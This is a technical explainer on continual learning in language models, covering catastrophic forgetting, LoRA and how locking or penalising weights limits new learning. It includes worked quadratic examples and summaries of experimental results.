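# The stability–plasticity trade-off in continual learning of language models, and how locking too many weights stops new learning

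## Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones

Continual learning means training one model on several tasks in turn, usually without going back to the data from earlier tasks. Language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They need continual learning when their developers want to add a skill or update their knowledge but cannot afford to retrain them from scratch. A model that lacks *stability* loses performance on what it learned before, and one that lacks *plasticity* fails to learn what the new data should have taught it. Improving one tends to reduce the other. Researchers were concerned with this trade-off in brains before anyone encountered it in language models.

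### Weights, losses and task sequences

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a language model usually has billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For text, it is normally the average of $-\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ over the tokens $w_t$, so it is high when the model assigned low probability to the tokens that came next. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a small distance in the direction opposite to its entry's sign, scaled by a factor called the learning rate. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has already been trained on a vast body of general text (pretraining),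 using a much smaller set of examples for a particular job.

A task sequence is the series of tasks on which developers train a model one after another, usually without the earlier tasks' full data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model to summarise meetings, then to write code, then to answer multiple-choice science questions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, write the aim as a small total loss over all $T$ tasks:

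$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $f_\theta$ for the model and $D_t$ for the examples of task $t$. But by the time the science questions arrive, the company may have deleted the meeting transcripts for privacy reasons. It then cannot compute the first term of the sum, let alone reduce it.

What counts as one task is partly a choice. "Writing code" could be a single task or five, one per programming language. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate a second network whose weights drifted along a fixed path, and divided the same path into coarser or finer tasks. With total computation held constant, finer divisions changed which parts of the path the network retained, and reversing the order of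 the tasks reversed the pattern of forgetting. Although this was a toy setting, the result is reason enough to be careful when comparing forgetting figures from sequences divided into tasks differently, even for the same method.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Forgetting is the drop in an old task's score after training on later tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe it could be, using a small network that learned sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that the network first practised the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it got them all right, then practised the 17 that include a two. Within one to five rounds of practice on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later the score was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got every ones sum wrong. People also forget under comparable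 conditions, but gradually, which is why the network's forgetting is called "catastrophic".

French attributes the forgetting to storing everything in one set of weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalise to new examples, but it also means that learning a new example disturbs what the network learned from old ones. Each possible setting of the weights is like a point in a very large space. Training on the ones finds a point that works for them, but training on the twos then moves the network to a point that works for the twos, and nothing in the procedure favours a point that works for both. In some places, even a very short move wrecks earlier learning. McCloskey and Cohen tried several cures, including freezing some of the connections, but none reduced the forgetting enough.

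Hetherington and Seidenberg later found that a network that seemed to have lost its old associations could often relearn them very quickly, so a score of zero need not mean that the network has retained nothing. French adds that some forgetting is more severe. McRae and Hetherington reported that interference disappeared when a network had first trained on a random sample from a well-structured domain, because new examples then resembled what it had already learned.

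Language models have had far more pretraining than any network of that period, but they still forget. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questions they had got wrong in several benchmarks, then retested them on the questions they had originally answered correctly. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, learned 191 medical questions and forgot 264, or 46.5% of those it had known. The seven-billion-weight version learned 62 school science questions and forgot only 19, or 1.7% of those it had known. Forgetting evidently varies a great deal, and it can be severe even when the old and new questions come from the same benchmark.

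### The stability–plasticity dilemma

*Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013) traces the term "stability–plasticity" to Grossberg's 1980 paper, which asked how a brain can quickly learn a new friend's face without forgetting the faces of family. *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (Grossberg, 1984) asked how a system could achieve "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". In one of its examples, an adult's sense of where to reach for objects seems fixed for years, yet adapts rapidly when the person puts on prisms that invert the view. Another example was the visual cortex of kittens, which is malleable only during an early critical period. Pettigrew and Kasamatsu restored its plasticity after that period by adding noradrenaline, which suggests that the older cortex could still change but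 something was preventing it.

A system may be able to protect an old skill that is not worth keeping. Grossberg, for example, considers catastrophic forgetting a good property in motor learning, because the muscle settings that suited an infant's body would cause problems in an adult's.

For a long time, different researchers studied the two ends of the stability–plasticity dilemma. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, put catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum and *entrenchment* at the other. In simulations of word learning, networks made the fewest errors on the words they were trained on first, even when they were trained on later words just as often. One suspected cause was the S-shaped function in the network's units, which is almost flat when a unit's output is near 0 or 1, so that errors hardly change the weights. Adding 0.1 to the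 slope eliminated the effect in Mermillod and colleagues' simulations, although an earlier study had found that it persisted after a similar correction.

### Two losses and one set of weights

The conflict has a short mathematical form. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the loss on an earlier task and $L_{\text{new}}$ the loss on the current one, with gradients $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ at the present weights. A step on the new task with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $\theta$ by $\theta - \eta g_{\text{new}}$. If the step is small, the losses change by approximately

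$$\Delta L_{\text{new}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. The inner product of $g_{\text{new}}$ with itself is never negative, so the new loss falls. Its inner product with $g_{\text{old}}$ can be positive or negative. It is negative when the gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, and then the same step raises the old loss.

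A model with only two weights can illustrate the trade-off. Let its new-task gradient be $g_{\text{new}} = (1, 1)$, its old-task gradient $g_{\text{old}} = (1, -2)$ and its learning rate 0.1. One gradient step on the new task lowers the new loss by 0.2 but raises the old loss by 0.1, because the inner product of the two gradients is $1 - 2 = -1$. All the harm comes from the second weight. If the trainer locks that weight, the old loss falls by 0.1, but the new loss falls by only 0.1, half as much as before.

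Yang and colleagues, who derive the formula for the old loss, tested it on five models and four benchmarks. Among known questions whose gradients conflicted with the new material, they compared the third with the strongest conflict to the third with the weakest. On a general-knowledge exam, Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 48.9% of the strongly conflicting questions and 1.4% of the weakly conflicting ones. Most other combinations of model and benchmark showed the same pattern, though for LLaMA 3.2 3B on medical questions the rates were close, at 12.6% and 11.1%. When they broke the inner product down by weight, they found that 50–75% of the weights typically contributed to the harm, while the rest helped on the old questions.

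The formula holds only for small steps. A model that has just finished training on meeting summaries is near a low point of the summarising loss, where $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no change in the loss. The actual change there depends on curvature, which is how steeply the loss climbs as the weights move away. Some weights can change a lot without raising the loss much, while others can hardly change at all before it rises.

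New and old tasks do not always conflict. If the inner product of their gradients is positive, a step on the new task lowers both losses, and protecting the old task from that step would only hinder learning. For instance, practice at writing code might make a model better at following the layout a summary requires. Researchers call this kind of improvement backward transfer, and they call the help that old learning gives to a new task forward transfer. Similarity between tasks does not guarantee either kind of transfer. Korte and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same high similarity increased forgetting in some cases and reduced it in others, depending on which tasks had come before.

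### LoRA

Much fine-tuning of language models leaves the original weights alone. The usual technique is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced mainly to save memory and storage. A layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA locks $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction made of two thin matrices:

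$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the nearly 16.8 million in the original matrix. Raising the rank and applying LoRA to every matrix brings the method closer to full fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change.

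A model trained with LoRA can still forget, even though the original weights $W_0$ never change. Each adapted layer adds a learned correction to the output of $W_0$, and a correction learned for code is still added when the model processes a meeting transcript. Removing the correction restores the original model but loses the new skill. Yang and colleagues observed forgetting under LoRA as well.

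On average, LoRA leads to less forgetting than full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports five runs in which BERT, an older and smaller language model, learned a sequence of sentence-classification tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. Yet final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. Full fine-tuning finished ahead even after forgetting more, so the LoRA model must have been well over five points behind when it first learned the tasks. Among the parameter-efficient methods that *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared, LoRA had the lowest mean forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, while a variant called DoRA had higher mean scores on the new task in 10 of 14 comparisons.

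Some of LoRA's advantage may come from the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces the finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning when each method runs only at the rate that is best for learning. But when lower rates are allowed and full fine-tuning uses the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) as pretraining, some fully fine-tuned version always learns more and forgets less than LoRA. Comparing the methods at one learning rate each therefore provides little evidence about whether locking weights itself reduces forgetting.

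### Fixed-answer and open-ended tasks

The sentence-classification tasks above are fixed-answer tasks, in which the model chooses from a known set of answers, as it does with multiple-choice science questions. Open-ended tasks call for free-form text or code. Early work on continual learning mostly dealt with fixed-answer tasks. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define each task by a set of labels. In one of their examples, the first task is to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, and the last is to tell an 8 from a 9. Hu and colleagues instead describe a task as pairs of token sequences, such as an article and its summary, or a question in English and the matching database query.

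A language model generates tokens whether it is answering a multiple-choice question or writing a summary or program, but these tasks differ in what counts as a correct answer. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, while random tokens score essentially zero as a summary or program. A meeting can also have many good summaries. Success on digit classification or multiple-choice exams does not show that a method works on code.

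### Over-protection

Protection is any rule that limits how much training on a new task can change what the model learned before. Locking, also called freezing, is the strictest form and keeps the chosen weights from changing at all. *Over-protection* is protection so strong or so broad that the model fails to learn a new task it could otherwise learn. Suppose the company trains the model to summarize meetings, locks most of its weights, and then trains it to write code. The summaries stay good, but the code doesn't run. If an unprotected copy trained on the same data writes working programs, then the model and the data were adequate, and the protection caused the failure.

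Researchers mostly call the measured size of this failure *intransigence*, a term from Chaudhry and colleagues. It is the gap between a reference model's score on the new task and the protected model's score. Chaudhry and colleagues used a reference model trained on the data of all tasks so far, but an unprotected model takes less compute to train and isolates the effect of the protection more directly. They expected stronger protection to reduce forgetting but increase intransigence. They wrote that the two are usually in strong opposition, and thought this suggested that the model had run out of capacity or that the method was using its capacity badly.

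Language models show the same pattern. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods and found that methods that train a model to match a reference model's outputs accumulated knowledge stably but resisted new updates, while prompt-based methods fitted new material quickly but overwrote earlier capabilities. Long training can also erode the ability to learn even when no weights are locked, so poor learning late in a sequence is not always caused by over-protection. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, and others call this separate problem loss of plasticity.

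Chen and colleagues divide the remedies for forgetting into three families, and *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides them into four. A slightly finer division into six is more useful to someone choosing between them. Regularisation adds a penalty to the new task's loss that grows as weights important to the old tasks move away from their old values. Locking stops updates to chosen weights. Direction-restricting methods let the weights move, but only in directions that should do little harm to the old tasks. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into training on the new one. Distillation trains the model to match the outputs or internal states of a reference model, often a copy of itself from before the new task. Architectural methods add separate weights for each new task.

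## Why locking weights can stop new learning

In the model with two weights, locking one halved the improvement that a single gradient step made on the new task. More steps can sometimes make up the difference, but no amount of training can if every solution to the new task requires changing a locked weight. Working out the lowest loss that a protected model could reach with unlimited training helps tell these cases apart.

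### The lowest loss a protected model can reach

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights when training on the new task begins, and $\delta$ the total change that training makes to them. Near $\theta_0$, a quadratic approximates the new loss:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta_0+\delta) \approx L_{\text{new}}(\theta_0) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the new loss at $\theta_0$, and $H$ is the Hessian of that loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. Each diagonal entry gives the curvature for one weight on its own. The off-diagonal entries describe how weights interact, and so whether moving one can make up for not moving another.

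Protection confines $\delta$ to a free subspace, which is the set of changes that the rule still allows. Any such change has the form $\delta = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ are independent allowed directions and $z$ lists how far the model moves along each. When the rule is locking, each column of $U$ has a 1 at one unlocked weight and zeros everywhere else. Substituting $Uz$ for $\delta$ gives a quadratic in $z$ with slope $U^\top g + U^\top HUz$. The slope is zero at $z = -(U^\top HU)^{-1}U^\top g$, so the largest possible drop in the loss is

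$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top U\,(U^\top HU)^{-1}\,U^\top g.$$

The formula requires the loss to curve upwards in every free direction, since otherwise the quadratic has no single lowest point. Removing a column from $U$ cannot increase the drop, because the larger subspace already contained every change in the smaller one. Within the approximation, neither longer training nor a better optimiser can exceed this limit. Removing a column may also leave the drop unchanged, and the next example shows how much the effect depends on which column is removed.

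### An example with four weights

Suppose a model has four weights, all starting at 0. The new loss has a curvature of 1 in each weight, and the weights do not interact. The loss is lowest when the weights are at 3, 2, 1 and 1, so it starts at $\tfrac{1}{2}(9+4+1+1) = 7.5$. A free weight can reach its target, but a locked weight stays at 0 and adds half the square of its distance from the target to the remaining loss.

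| Locked weights | Share of weights locked | Lowest loss | Share of starting loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| $w_1$ | 25% | 4.5 | 60% |
| $w_3, w_4$ | 50% | 1 | 13% |
| $w_2, w_3, w_4$ | 75% | 3 | 40% |
| $w_1, w_2$ | 50% | 6.5 | 87% |

Locking $w_1$ alone does more harm than locking the other three weights together. The harm depends more on how much the locked weights overlap with those the new task needs to change than on how many are locked. If the trainer locked one weight at random, 25% of the loss would remain on average, so the number of locked weights is a fair guide to the harm when the choice is random. But trainers lock the weights that the old task relies on, and there is evidence that importance scores overlap between tasks.

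Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II*, gives an even simpler case. A model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0, and only $x$ can move. One task has the loss $((x-1)^2+y^2)/2$ and another has the loss $(x^2+(y-1)^2)/2$. Both losses start at 0.5 and have identical curvature, but training can reduce the first to 0 and cannot lower the second at all. An earlier version of the paper proposed a capacity threshold, a test for when a model no longer has enough room for a new task. After Akihito Sudo supplied counterexamples, Okanohara withdrew the threshold and concluded that counting dimensions could not fix it.

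### Soft penalties and slowed weights

Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known regularisation method, gives each weight an importance score $F$ and multiplies all the scores by one strength $\lambda$. For a single weight with old value 0, new target $w^*$ and curvature $h$ on the new task, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h(w-w^*)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda F w^2.$$

The slope is zero at $w = \frac{h}{h+\lambda F}\,w^*$, so the weight stops partway to its target. The share of the new loss that remains is $\left(\frac{\lambda F}{h+\lambda F}\right)^2$. With $h=1$ and $\lambda F=9$, the weight moves a tenth of the way and 81% of the loss remains. With $h=1$ and $\lambda F=1$, it moves halfway and 25% remains. To remove at least 99% of the loss, $\lambda F$ must be no more than a ninth of $h$. Only the ratio of $\lambda F$ to $h$ matters, so a strength that is harmless for one new task can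 prevent most learning on another whose loss has lower curvature.

A penalty can also hinder new learning more than a lock does if it covers more weights. In the four-weight example, a penalty with $\lambda F=9$ on all four weights leaves a loss of about 6.1, whereas locking only $w_1$ leaves 4.5.

Some methods slow weights down instead of locking them. *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning* (Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SPG, which multiplies each weight's gradient by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is an importance score between 0 and 1. In the quadratic model, this slows learning without changing the target, unless $\gamma$ is exactly 1, which locks the weight. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step closes 1% of the remaining distance instead of 10%, and about 13% of the loss is left after 100 steps. A trainer who stopped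 there might blame the remaining loss on over-protection, when more steps would remove it. This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser common in language-model training, would largely cancel a constant slowdown because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

Okanohara shows that slow weights can also lead to forgetting when training has a limited budget, measured as the squared size of the training input added up over time. In one example, a new task requires two weights to sum to 1. The first weight can change without harming the old task, but it responds to training at half strength. The second responds at full strength but must stay at 0 to preserve the old task. The solution that uses the least budget moves the first weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.8. Solving the new task without harming the old one takes five times as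 much budget. A model with a budget between these two amounts can learn the new task, but only by forgetting part of the old one.

### How locks accumulate

Locking weights after each task may do little harm to learning on the second task but a lot by the ninth. If a trainer locks a share $s$ of the remaining free weights after each task, then $(1-s)^t$ of all the weights are still free after $t$ tasks. At 20% per task, 17% are free after eight tasks, and at 50%, only 0.4% are. To keep a tenth of the weights free after 20 tasks, the trainer can lock only about 11% of the remaining free weights each time.

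How many weights stay free depends heavily on how much the sets locked for different tasks overlap. If every task locked the same 20% of the network, the other 80% would stay free, but if each task locked a non-overlapping 20% of the whole network, no free weights would remain after five tasks.

Konishi and colleagues measured how locked weights accumulate in HAT, a method that learns which units of a network each task uses and then blocks updates to the weights feeding those units. They trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on 100 kinds of object divided into 20 tasks. HAT had locked 15.9% of the weights after the first task, 98.2% after the tenth and 99.6% after the last. Over the first ten tasks, the share of free weights shrank by about a third per task, twice the rate of the first task. When the researchers divided the same images into ten tasks instead, HAT had locked 1.9% of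 the weights after the first task and 41.8% after the last.

HAT forgot nothing, but on these object-recognition tasks it learned later tasks less well. Averaged over the 20 tasks, its accuracy on each new task was 4.6 percentage points below that of a separate network trained only on that task. The shortfall was small for a network with almost every weight locked, partly because each task had its own trainable output layer and could use the outputs of locked weights. On ten tasks that involved reading different people's handwriting, HAT ended with 97.9% of the weights locked, yet new tasks scored 2.9 points higher on average than with separate networks. In terms of the quadratic model, the old weights were already close to what the next writer's symbols required, so locking them prevented few useful changes.

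After the 20 object-recognition tasks, SPG had fully blocked only 5.2% of the weights. Its accuracy on new tasks was 5.0 points higher than that of separate networks, but it later lost 5.9 points on old tasks. Its final average was still higher than HAT's (75.9% versus 71.8%).

Methods that protect directions, such as gradient projection, leave fewer directions free for new learning as tasks accumulate. In a space of $d$ dimensions, if each task protects $k$ new independent directions, $d-kt$ are left after $t$ tasks. With 4,096 dimensions and 256 new directions per task, half are protected after eight tasks and all of them after sixteen. If a task uses a direction that an earlier task already protects, that direction doesn't reduce the number left any further.

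A single task can require many directions. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) counts one direction for every output on every training example, so a classifier with ten outputs and 1,000 examples would need up to 10,000. For this method, the space has as many dimensions as the network has weights. In practice, the method works with fewer directions, such as one per example.

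Models with fewer dimensions run out of room for new learning sooner. *Expandable and Differentiable Dual Memories with Orthogonal Regularization for Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (2025) describes a model that stores knowledge in memory slots with 256 dimensions and trains new slots to be orthogonal (at right angles) to frozen ones. Its settings limit each level of the memory to about 250 frozen slots. If these were all independent, only about six dimensions would remain for anything new. *Continual Learning with Recursive Gradient Optimization* (2022) similarly warns that its assumption of spare capacity fails in narrow networks when the number of tasks approaches the number of channels in the narrowest layer, although the effect was not obvious in its experiments.

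### Why real networks tolerate many locks

The four-weight example assumes that each weight has its own target. Suppose instead that the new loss depends only on the sum of the weights, as in $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4-7)^2$. The loss can then reach zero even with any three weights locked, because the fourth can bring the sum to 7. The formula for the largest drop gives the same answer once $H$ includes the interactions between weights. Large networks have a similar but less exact redundancy, and many different settings of their weights solve the same task.

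*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many random free directions a task requires. If the solutions form a flat set, this is the total number of weights minus the dimension of that set. With fewer directions, the free subspace misses the solutions with probability one.

This subtraction can fail for curved sets. A plane and the surface of a sphere are both two-dimensional, but a random line through three-dimensional space is certain to hit the plane and may miss the sphere. Only a search over all three dimensions is certain to find the sphere. Requiring certainty makes the sphere look especially hard, and Araya and colleagues also propose a version that tolerates a small chance of failure.

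They then applied the idea to a network with one hidden layer of $M$ units that learns to imitate a smaller network with $R$ units. With $D \ge 5$ inputs, the larger network needs between $R(D-2)+M$ and $R(D+1)+M$ free directions. For 100 inputs, ten units in the smaller network and 1,000 in the larger one, this is between 1,980 and 2,010 directions, or about 2% of the larger network's 102,000 weights. The result assumes unlimited data, exact solutions and random free directions. It shows that a solution can be reached along those directions, but not that gradient descent will find it.

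Experiments on small image classifiers also found that a few free directions can be enough. In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained networks of up to about 272,000 weights inside random subspaces. The chance of reaching a given loss jumped from near 0 to near 1 once the number of free directions passed a threshold, which was a small fraction of the number of weights. Reaching a lower loss required more free directions. For high target accuracies, the threshold was lower when the network had already trained for a while without restriction.

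For a quadratic loss in $D$ dimensions, Larsen and colleagues derived an approximate upper limit on the threshold:

$$D - \sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{R^2+r_i^2}, \qquad r_i = \sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda_i}$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the target loss, $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along the $i$-th axis and $R$ is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. The width $r_i$ is how far the model can move along that axis before the loss exceeds the target. An axis whose width is ten times $R$ reduces the number of free directions required by 0.99, while an axis whose width is a tenth of $R$ reduces it by only 0.01. Starting nearer the minimum makes $R$ smaller, so fewer free directions are required. Pretraining may help in the same way, which would fit the finding that a language model can learn with only 0.1% of its weights free.

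The choice of directions still matters a great deal. Larsen and colleagues reached full accuracy with 20 to 60 directions when they used the main directions from an earlier unrestricted training run on the same task. Protecting old tasks can make new learning harder, because it removes directions that old tasks used and new tasks may also need. If locks did act like random restrictions, the sharp threshold would mean that they could accumulate over many tasks with little visible harm before new learning suddenly failed.

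The quadratic describes the loss only near the starting point, and a long training run may enter a region with different slopes and curvature. For tasks that require large changes to the weights, the calculated drop in loss is therefore a rough guide rather than a strict limit.

### Hardness and capacity limits

Because weights can be redundant, locking them can also block a solution to both tasks. Let the old loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2)^2$ and the new loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-3)^2$, with both weights at 0. The old task depends on both weights, so locking both protects it but leaves the new loss at 4.5. At $(3,-3)$, both losses are 0. The model could have reached this setting without increasing the old loss by raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount.

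Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, studied how hard it is in general to find such a shared solution. They represent each task by the set of weight settings that pass some test on it. To avoid forgetting, a model that has learned several tasks must have weights that belong to all of their sets. The paper proves that an algorithm guaranteed to find such weights is solving an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm also needs perfect memory, which means it must be able to reconstruct at least one example of every distinct kind of solution still compatible with the past tasks. This takes far more information than a mask and one set of weights hold.

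The proofs require the model to pass every task, place almost no restriction on which tasks may arrive, and allow regions of any flat-sided shape. Under those conditions, the problem is NP-hard even for linear models. This worst-case result does not imply that learning to summarise and then to code is hard. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that many other NP-hard problems have fast approximate solutions with guarantees, and that nobody had yet looked for one in continual learning. They also use the result to explain why replay tends to beat regularisation. Stored examples carry information about the shape of the old region, while a regularisation penalty is based on an assumed shape.

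Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025), in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, define a capacity measure that adds up the worst losses on past and future tasks, so a higher value is worse. They proved that it grows without limit if each new task keeps differing from earlier ones by at least a fixed amount. They assume that the loss is smooth and that each change in the data shifts the loss at the current solution by at least a fixed amount. The proof depends heavily on the second assumption, which excludes a network redundant enough to absorb a new task without changing its loss. Their analysis covers replay with and without regularisation, and their experiments go up to a language model with 134 million weights. Neither covers locking, so the result doesn't show how many weights can be locked before a model stops learning new tasks.

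### How many weights to train

He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, come closer to that question. They compare a model that trains all its weights on the new task with one that locks a shared set and trains only a task-specific set. Their theory assumes a linear model, two tasks, squared loss, and inputs and noise drawn from a bell curve. With the total number of weights fixed, the number of trainable weights that minimises forgetting simplifies to

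$$p_2 = \frac{n_2+1}{1-\sqrt{\eta/\xi}}, \qquad \xi>\eta>0.$$

Here $n_2$ is the number of new examples. $\xi$ falls as the task-specific weights of the two tasks get further apart, while $\eta$ rises with noise and with the distance between the shared weights that suit each task. With 99 new examples, the best number of trainable weights is 200 when $\xi$ is four times $\eta$, and 341 when it is twice $\eta$. Tasks that differ more therefore need more trainable weights, even when the only aim is to limit forgetting. If there are barely more trainable weights than examples, fitting the new data can push those weights to extreme values, which harms the old task too.

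The formula applies only when there are more trainable weights than new examples, so that the partly locked model can fit all its new training data exactly. It does not cover the worst over-protection, in which too few weights are free to fit the data. For the cases it does cover, He and colleagues also proved that locking causes less forgetting than full training when the solutions to the two tasks are close together.

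Experiments with image classifiers measured both sides of the trade-off. The table gives accuracy on each task just after training on it, and accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence.

| Dataset | New tasks, all weights trained | New tasks, most weights locked | Final average, all weights trained | Final average, most weights locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 91.8% | 90.4% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
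| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 60.7% | 57.4% | 42.3% | 43.4% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 57.3% | 56.3% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Permuted MNIST (digits) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 76.0% | 76.8% |

Locking lowered new-task accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 3.4 points, but raised the final average accuracy on three of them. Its effect on forgetting depended on how similar the tasks were, as the theory predicts. The locked model forgot 1.6 points less than the fully trained one when He and colleagues made the CIFAR-100 tasks more alike by giving them shared categories. It forgot 0.8 points more when they corrupted the images in the bird tasks to make those tasks less alike.

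They also tried an adaptive method that locks more of the network when the new task's gradient points in much the same direction as the previous task's, and less otherwise. On CIFAR-100 it reached 67.3% on new tasks, compared with 60.7% for training every weight, with slightly less forgetting.

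## Why open-ended tasks may be harder to learn with locked weights

He et al. found that locking most of an image classifier barely reduced new learning, but classification may be an easy case. A classifier can often learn a new task by making new use of what it already computes, and experiments on classification provide strong evidence for this. A model that has to write programs may need to change its output at many tokens, or to acquire facts and procedures it lacks. If so, a lock that barely affects classification could prevent the model from learning an open-ended task. The evidence for this is mixed. Locking weights can stop a model from learning new facts, but long answers do not seem to be hard to learn in themselves.

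### Classifying with locked features

When a language model reads a text, it computes a list of numbers, called features, for each token. Let $h(x)$ be the features from which the model classifies an input $x$. A classifier then needs only one row of weights $v_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each possible answer $c$:

$$\text{score}_c = v_c\cdot h(x) + b_c$$

The model chooses the answer with the highest score. If messages asking for a new bank card already have different features from messages disputing a charge, training the rows $v_c$ is enough to tell them apart, and all the weights that compute $h$ can stay locked.

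Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, built a method called SEQ\* on this idea. It briefly trains the whole model on the first task as a warm-up, then locks it. For each later task, it trains only new output rows and locks the old ones. An optional step reserves rows for future answers, which requires knowing the number of tasks in advance. The table gives accuracy over all tasks after the last one for Pythia 410M, a small open language model.

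| Benchmark | Fine-tuning with no protection | Best of six rival methods | SEQ\* | SEQ\* with reserved rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (user requests) | 9.3% | 47.1% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| Banking77 (bank queries) | 14.9% | 57.0% | 53.8% | 67.1% |
| FewRel (relations in a sentence) | 13.4% | 37.1% | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| TACRED (relations in a sentence) | 12.6% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 44.3% |
| Topic3Datasets (article topics) | 19.7% | 74.5% | 50.8% | 70.6% |

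The warm-up matters because the pretrained features do not suit every classification task. Zheng and colleagues trained a fresh output layer on the data of all tasks at once to test how well the locked features supported classification. On CLINC150, it scored 91% both before the warm-up and at the end of the sequence. On FewRel, it scored 52% before the warm-up and 77% at the end. When labelling names in text with fine-grained categories, SEQ\* scored 28.2% and a rival method scored 34.7%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that categories such as "airport" and "hotel" may not have appeared in the pretraining data.

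Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, left out even the warm-up. Their method, KLDA, expands the locked features into 5,000 new ones, $z$, using random cosine functions, so that a linear rule can draw curved boundaries between answers. It stores the mean $\mu_c$ of these features for each answer and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together. The score of an answer is

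$$z^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

With BART, an older language model, KLDA came within 1.3 points of fine-tuning the whole model on all the tasks together, or beat it: 95.9% versus 95.3% on CLINC, 92.2% versus 91.4% on Banking, 94.1% versus 94.8% on the encyclopedia benchmark DBpedia, and 87.3% versus 88.6% on HWU, another set of user requests. Choosing the answer with the nearest mean, using the same locked model, scored 12 to 21 points lower than KLDA. The simpler method's lower accuracy therefore came mostly from how it used the model's features, not from the features themselves.

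Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that the approach still depends on the model having suitable features. On Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 kinds of object, KLDA scored 83.2% with a locked image model, compared with 86.4% for joint fine-tuning.

Other forms of protection also do well on classification. In *Continual Gradient Low-Rank Projection Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) restricted the directions of updates over four classification tasks. The final average was 79.8%, close to the 80.0% from joint training.

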